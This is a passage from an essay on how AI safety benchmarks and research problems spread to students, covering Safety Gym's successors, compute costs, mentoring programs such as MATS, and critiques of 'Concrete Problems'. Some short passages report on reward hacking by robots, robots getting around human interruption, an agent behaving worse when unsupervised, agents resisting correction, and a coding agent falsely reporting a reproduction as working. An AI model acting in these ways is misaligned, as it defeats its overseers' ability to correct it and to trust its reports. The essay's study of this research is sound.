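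The most substantial replacement, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), came after MuJoCo became free. Developed at Peking University, it rebuilt Safety Gym, added two robots, multi-agent tasks and more realistic images, and compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Users can install the software with one command and define a new environment in about 100 lines of code. The paper lists its ten authors' affiliations but not their positions, so it is unclear whether the project was student work.

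Peking University also produced *OmniSafe* (2023), which provides algorithms and tools for running many experiments at once. Gronauer now directs users of Bullet-Safety-Gym to Safety-Gymnasium, which is at least one clear sign of uptake.

All these substitutes keep the formal problem that Ray and colleagues proposed, though Safety-Gymnasium adds new kinds of tasks and measurements to the benchmark.

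### What free code did not pay for

With free environments, students rarely had to build a simulated world, which can take months, or persuade readers that a home-made score was fair. Safety Gym came with tasks, a cost limit, published results and the code for all five algorithms. SafeLife, released the same year, offered much of this for research on side effects and did not require a licensed simulator.

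Computing still cost money, and training one algorithm three times in all 18 Safety Gym environments takes 2.16 billion simulated steps, because each Doggo run needs 100 million. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended a set of six environments for people with small budgets, which takes 450 million steps. A later package, *mjx-safety-gym*, reimplements the tasks to run entirely on a graphics processor, which speeds up large experiments.

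TechTalks' *What MuJoCo's acquisition means for DeepMind's AI & robotics research* (2021) argues that license fees were a very small part of the cost of training AI for robots. That is right for a project as large as its example, a robotic hand that OpenAI trained on about 30,000 processor cores, but it can be wrong for a student's. Matthew Rahtz spent $850 on computing for his whole reproduction of preference learning, less than a third of the lowest price that Yang and colleagues gave for a one-year institutional license. Yang and colleagues ran their own experiments on a single workstation with one graphics card.

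Debugging was a major burden for Rahtz. He used free software and a published method, and still needed about eight months. A shared interface prevents some errors, but it would not have revealed a missing normalization step inside his reward model.

Supervision was just as hard to replace. Yang was in a doctoral program, and most of the students who extended the problem lists had supervisors or coauthors who knew the field. Someone who downloads a benchmark gets no such help and has to judge alone whether a surprising result is real or caused by a bug.

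A ready-made benchmark can make it harder to choose a good research question. The obvious question in Safety Gym is how to earn more reward within the cost limit. That gives a newcomer somewhere to start, but a slightly better score on the same tasks adds little to the problem list. The benchmark does not score work on where the costs should come from or whether an average limit is a reasonable definition of safety.

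Open environments lowered the cost of starting, but it is harder to establish whether they led more people to contribute something new. The gridworlds and Procgen made several student extensions practical. Safety Gym's substitutes mainly show that people were willing to rebuild an environment when the original was inconvenient to use.

### When a laboratory stops maintaining its software

Free code also needs upkeep, and OpenAI marked Safety Gym as an archive and told users to expect no updates. It had tested the package on Mac OS Mojave and Ubuntu 16.04, both now old. Ji and colleagues point out that mujoco-py, the software that connected Safety Gym to MuJoCo, received no support after 2021 and depended on particular compiler versions. MuJoCo itself became free at about the time that support ended.

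DeepMind's gridworlds aged better. The company had archived the repository by April 2024, when it had 593 stars and 117 copies by other users. The instructions from Leike and colleagues still recommend an old version of NumPy, a standard numerical library, because newer ones conflicted with TensorFlow. But the environments need only a few small packages, and TensorFlow is needed only to run the project's tests, which helps explain why researchers could still use the gridworlds in 2026.

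Substitutes can disappear too. According to Freethink's summary of DeepMind's view, students and academics make most open-source simulators, and upkeep suffers when they graduate or move on. Gronauer's repository opened in March 2021, was last changed in July 2023 and is now archived. PKU-Alignment's *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) was still being updated in February 2025.

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, keeps the tasks usable, but its scores may not be comparable with earlier results. Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point and Car robots because the originals shook too much. This probably improves the tasks, but a student who compares a new Safety-Gymnasium score with a 2019 Safety Gym score would be comparing different robots. To be sure that a new algorithm is better, the student has to rerun the old one in Safety-Gymnasium, which takes some of the computing time that the published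 results were supposed to save.

### Coding agents and the cost of reproduction

Coding agents can reduce the time people spend writing and debugging experiments, which free environments did little to reduce. If a reproduction consists of 20 tasks of a few hours each and an agent completes half of them without help, a person would still have to help with the other 10. That would still save a lot of time for someone in Rahtz's position, who had to watch long training runs and work out why they had failed.

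The agents are not free either, so access to them may come to divide well-funded researchers from others, as access to MuJoCo once did.

Coding agents also make it more important to know what a correct result looks like. Rahtz's reward model predicted the comparisons accurately even while training failed, so an agent that checked only that accuracy would have reported that the reproduction was working.

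## How the problems reached students and how the results traveled back

A student can download a gridworld in minutes, but first has to hear about the problem it illustrates. Students could hear about such problems from a supervisor, a funded laboratory, a reading group, a workshop or an online forum. The help available through these routes ranged from a great deal to almost none.

### Supervisors, grants and meetings

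The problems reached students most directly through a supervisor or coauthor who had written one of the lists or was about to. Jan Leike supervised John Aslanides a year before the gridworlds paper, and Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of *Concrete Problems*, worked with Alexander Pan on reward hacking. Such a mentor can tell a student which objections researchers have already heard and which results would surprise them, which are hard to learn from a paper.

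Funders reached students less directly, by paying for the laboratories where the students worked. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy made a grant to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, two robotics researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, they proposed to look for reward hacking in real robots that keep learning as they work. A robot told to deliver a container of liquid, for example, might empty it first because that makes the trip easier. They also planned to stop robots by hand, or guide them, and see whether the robots learned to get around the interference.

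Their proposal covers several of the 2016 problems without citing *Concrete Problems*, though it cites Dragan's work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who later co-wrote Turner's paper on side effects. A grant could therefore fund work on the listed problems even if no one had started from the list. The proposal names no students, so it doesn't show whose work the money supported.

On May 30, 2018, Adrià Garriga Alonso led a 90-minute reading group session on side effects at the University of Cambridge's engineering department. *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects* (Garriga Alonso, 2018) listed *Concrete Problems* and "AI Safety Gridworlds" as relevant papers, but the session focused on two newer proposals. One was a method that queries a person about which side effects are acceptable. Garriga Alonso noted that it worked only in a restricted kind of MDP and would probably need too much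 human feedback. The group was to discuss how to improve such measures, days before DeepMind published relative reachability. A recent method with known faults is easier to turn into a project than a general problem, so a session like this may have helped students more than a list of problems alone.

Workshops reached a wider group. About 100 people attended a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) counted 35 accepted papers. Fourteen were on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, and only five were on long-term safety. One of those five used gridworlds to test a classifier that blocks catastrophic actions, much like the Blocker from Oxford. A panel called for more complex tests, such as having an agent build in Minecraft without touching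 existing structures. SafeLife, released the same year, tests a similar ability, though there is no evidence that the panel inspired it.

Online forums were open to people with no supervisor, grant or conference budget. Turner first proposed attainable utility preservation in a forum post, and the goal misgeneralization team found its keys-and-chests game in another. Readers could also give students some of the criticism they would otherwise get from a supervisor.

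### What Feynman diagrams suggest about personal contact

The history of Feynman diagrams, an older research tool, suggests that personal contact matters more than publication. The diagrams are simple line drawings that help physicists organize long calculations about particles. Each drawing stands for one term in the calculation, so drawing every way two electrons can exchange two particles of light shows which terms to add up. Richard Feynman presented the diagrams at a private meeting in 1948, where nobody seemed able to follow him.

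The historian David Kaiser traced how Feynman diagrams spread in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005). Feynman's younger colleague Freeman Dyson published step-by-step rules and taught the method to other young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Those researchers then took jobs at other universities and taught their own students. This network wrote more than four-fifths of the articles with Feynman diagrams in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954. Kaiser reports in *Teaching Feynman's Tools* (2020) that 37 percent of first-time users were graduate students and 45 percent were postdocs. At the University of Pennsylvania, where nobody belonged to the network, a graduate student was told to change topics or drop out.

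The Cold War provided a rough natural experiment. Soviet physicists had almost no personal contact with American physicists from about 1948 to 1954, but they could read the Americans' papers. Soviet journals published no Feynman diagrams until 1952 and only 12 articles with them in the next two years. One physicist, who had spent a year studying the method for secret work on the hydrogen bomb, wrote six of the 12. The articles all followed Dyson's rules closely. Meanwhile, American physicists were adapting the diagrams to nuclear particles, for which Dyson's method of calculation broke down.

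The comparison is imperfect because secrecy affected Soviet physics in other ways. A group in Tokyo also learned the method from Dyson's unpublished papers after months of study, but its members had less to learn because they had already been developing similar techniques.

If AI safety problems spread in the same way, most students who extended the lists should have had personal links to established researchers, and those who worked from papers alone should have stayed close to the published methods. The known cases fit this fairly well. Aslanides, Pan and the camp team that studied corrupted rewards all had such links. The student essays from Gothenburg and Mathias Nilsen's thesis in Oslo have no known links to the people who wrote the lists, and they mainly applied existing methods, although Nilsen's results went somewhat further.

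However, well-connected projects are more likely to be published and noticed, so the known cases could show this pattern even if personal contact did not improve the research.

Shared code also weakens the comparison with physics, because a student in 2018 could run DeepMind's environments without having met anyone who built them, whereas a physicist in 1950 had to practice the diagrams by hand.

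### Problems that come with tools

The sociologist Joan Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), gave more weight to tools of this kind. She asked why so many cancer researchers turned to molecular biology in the early 1980s, and credited a standardized package that combined a theory with the means to test it. The theory was that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes. The tools were techniques for copying and reading DNA, which researchers could by then learn from manuals and carry out with materials ordered by mail. One student with no experience of reading DNA worked out about 1,000 units of a sequence in seven months, then finished the rest of the molecule for his thesis. The US National Institutes of Health supported 54 projects on cancer genes in 1983 and 648 in 1987.

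The package let people construct what Fujimura called "doable" problems. A laboratory can solve such a problem with the skills, money and time it has, and the answer matters to people outside the laboratory. Students needed doable problems to finish their degrees. One student who had switched to studying cancer genes recalled a professor's advice: "There's the funding, go for it." But a senior scientist complained that young researchers who needed quick results avoided the fundamental questions and made small additions in a "well-plowed field".

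*Concrete Problems* was an attempt to pose doable problems. Amodei and colleagues wanted questions that were ready for experiments and also "relevant to the cutting edge of AI systems", so that other machine learning researchers would care about the answers. But the paper came without software, so it was only half a package. From Fujimura's account, one would expect student work to increase once the gridworlds supplied the software, and to concentrate on the problems with ready-made environments.

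The record loosely fits this account. Most of the known theses and camp projects came after the gridworlds, and many used them or something similar. Fewer dealt with scalable oversight, which DeepMind had left out of its suite. But there are too few cases to rule out other explanations, such as generally growing interest in deep RL. Turner's work also fits the account poorly, because a newcomer who adopts a package normally accepts its theory, but Turner used DeepMind's environments to test a rival to DeepMind's measure.

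Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied a narrower question, which was how machine learning researchers choose datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalog of papers and the datasets they use. For each task, such as face recognition, they calculated how unequally researchers used the available datasets. If researchers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and the average over n datasets is x̄, the Gini coefficient is:

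G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiplied this by n / (n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Four datasets with 24, 10, 4 and 2 uses have a coefficient of 0.6, which was the median for all tasks in 2020. Use had become more concentrated since 2015. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers often borrowed a dataset designed for another task instead of using a newer one made for their own.

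AI safety students largely followed the same pattern. They relied on environments from a few famous laboratories, such as DeepMind's gridworlds and OpenAI's Procgen, which was not designed for safety research. Environments built by individuals generally found few users. For example, riveSunder's free alternative to Safety Gym has no known outside users. However, DeepMind adopted grids built by an AI Safety Camp team, and Peking University's Safety-Gymnasium has replaced OpenAI's Safety Gym. A laboratory may notice a useful environment from newcomers more easily in a small field than in one with thousands of datasets.

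### How results reached the laboratories

Results often traveled back by the same routes as the problems. Rohin Shah advised the camp team whose CoinRun experiment he later rebuilt, and Matthew Rahtz interned at the center at Berkeley that later adopted his code.

A thesis in a university archive has no such route back to the laboratories. The Gothenburg essays and Nilsen's thesis drew on ideas from the laboratories, but there is no sign that the laboratories used the students' results.

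Forum posts spread faster than papers, but people outside the forums may never see them. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of this discussion takes place, and acknowledged this as a limitation. A review with these rules would have missed the first version of Turner's method and the first report of the goal misgeneralization experiments.

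### Did the 2016 list narrow the field?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024), who worked at the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued that a list like the one in *Concrete Problems* can draw attention away from some problems by making others easy to work on. They compared three of the list's five problems with failures of real systems and concluded that its vocabulary missed important causes. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) dates their paper to a 2020 workshop, so the criticism is nearly as old as much of the student work.

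For safe exploration they chose two fatal car crashes, which show that an off-switch that works in a gridworld doesn't help if the person supervising the system isn't paying attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review recordings of their operators but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida. The driver could have taken control at any time but relied too much on the system.

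Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was a version of IBM's Watson that was supposed to recommend cancer treatments. A Texas hospital had spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws denied Watson access to patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. For side effects, they pointed to harms from building a system rather than from its actions, such as poorly paid workers labeling disturbing images. A penalty on an agent's actions would not cover these harms, because they occur before the agent acts.

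Some of Raji and Dobbe's evidence is weaker than it looks. They blame the end of the Watson project partly on its failure to adapt to a cancer drug from 2018, but the article they cite for the shutdown is from 2017. They also compare the Uber crash with DeepMind's absent-supervisor gridworld, where the agent behaves worse because nobody is watching, but nothing suggests that the Uber car behaved worse for that reason.

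Both cars also failed technically. Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. These errors look like distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe left out. The crashes therefore show that technical research is not enough to prevent accidents, but not that researchers studied the wrong technical problems.

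The criticism is stronger on method. Raji and Dobbe wanted researchers to start from real failures and work back to the problems, whereas the 2016 list started with an imaginary cleaning robot. Accident reports are often public, so a student could have studied the Tempe crash with even less equipment than a gridworld requires. *Concrete Problems* proposed no projects of that kind. Dobbe returned to the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

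Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worried about a different kind of narrowing. They thought people increasingly equated AI safety with preventing human extinction, and that this could drive away researchers who cared about safety for other reasons. Their review sorts the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, such as agents that resist correction. Safe exploration was another type, and the Safety Gym paper was among its most cited examples.

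This suggests that the 2016 list did not narrow the field as a whole, at least in peer-reviewed work. But the result depends partly on the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for variations of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" alone would find many papers on noisy data by people who may never have considered themselves safety researchers. Their search also ended in November 2023. At the 2019 workshop, adversarial examples crowded out other topics, though they are not one of the five concrete problems.

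The list probably narrowed the range of problems newcomers worked on more than it narrowed the field as a whole. Whether that was a loss depends on what the newcomers would have worked on otherwise. Rahtz found that the hardest part of research was thinking of ideas concrete enough to test, and a list with suggested experiments supplies some of those ideas.

Shared problems also help an unknown researcher get a fair hearing. Koch and colleagues point out that large institutions can pay for a benchmark that everyone uses, and that a common measure makes it easy to agree on what a contribution is worth. Because Turner tested his measure on DeepMind's own environments, DeepMind's researchers could compare his results directly with theirs. If he had designed every test himself, they would have had more reason to doubt his results, however good the idea was.

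The benefit is greatest at the start of a career, and the downside grows if people never move on. A student loses little by spending a term on a box-pushing puzzle, but if the field still judged side-effect methods mainly by that puzzle ten years later, it would have the problem Fujimura's senior scientist described.

### What mentoring programs report

Newer programs combine several of these routes by giving newcomers a mentor, money and a group of peers. One of the largest is MATS, a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. For autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. That monthly computing budget is more than nine times what Rahtz spent on computing for his whole reproduction. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year.

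MATS publishes running totals when it recruits.

| Recruiting notice | Participants so far | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, ninth program | More than 450 | More than 115 | More than 5,200 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 446 | More than 150 | More than 7,400 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | More than 500 | More than 200 | More than 12,300 |

The first two counts of participants differ slightly, so the figures are probably approximate. According to the latest notice, 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded active startups in the field. Participants coauthored the papers, often with established mentors, so the totals don't show how much of the work was theirs or whether it added to an existing agenda.

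In an older survey, from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, 46 percent of the total. Four-fifths had no doctorate. About half were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Since starting the program, 68 percent had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Their answers also support Kaiser's emphasis on personal contact, since 72 percent called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said the same of their peers.

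The missing answers could considerably change the estimated share of alumni working on alignment. The 72 respondents imply a total of about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. About 56 respondents were working on alignment in some form. The true share would be 36 percent if none of those who did not reply were doing so, and 90 percent if all of them were.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni drew 123 responses. According to an unsigned analysis for MATS, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound on the program's impact. The analysis's text and table don't match. In the text, respondents credit connections and credentials more often than skills, but in the table "increased research/technical skill" comes first, with 32 mentions against 30 for a stronger résumé and 24 for professional connections. The share working at AI safety organizations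 is 50 to 80 percent or more in the text, but at least 83 percent for every cohort in the table.

Çağatan and Zhao's work at SPAR, another mentoring program, shows that such programs can still produce research on the 2017 problems, but one paper can't show how SPAR's participants usually fare.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A high success rate among alumni doesn't measure a program's effect. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so without the fellowship. The program then changed 20 careers. This is a serious problem for MATS because applicants who can pass its selection would often have found another way into the field. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 120, or one in 18, received offers.

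Alumni surveys give only limited evidence of what MATS changed. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines two different answers, and alumni may find it hard to imagine how their careers would have gone if MATS had rejected them. Arb Research's estimate of 5 to 10 percent for AI Safety Camp is not directly comparable with the 80 percent from MATS, because it adjusts for people who would have joined the field anyway, while the MATS figure only counts jobs.

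A better method, which neither survey uses, would compare applicants who narrowly received an offer with those who narrowly missed one. For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants and sent about 600 to a final stage, where mentors ranked them and put some on a waiting list. People just above and just below the cutoff for an offer should be similar in ability and motivation. If MATS followed both groups for a few years, the difference in their papers and jobs would give a reasonable estimate of what the fellowship added.

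Even that estimate would understate what mentoring does for someone who would otherwise get none, because some rejected applicants would join SPAR or a similar program. It would also miss cases where a mentor's reference helps a fellow win a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, which changes the fellow's career but not the amount of safety research.
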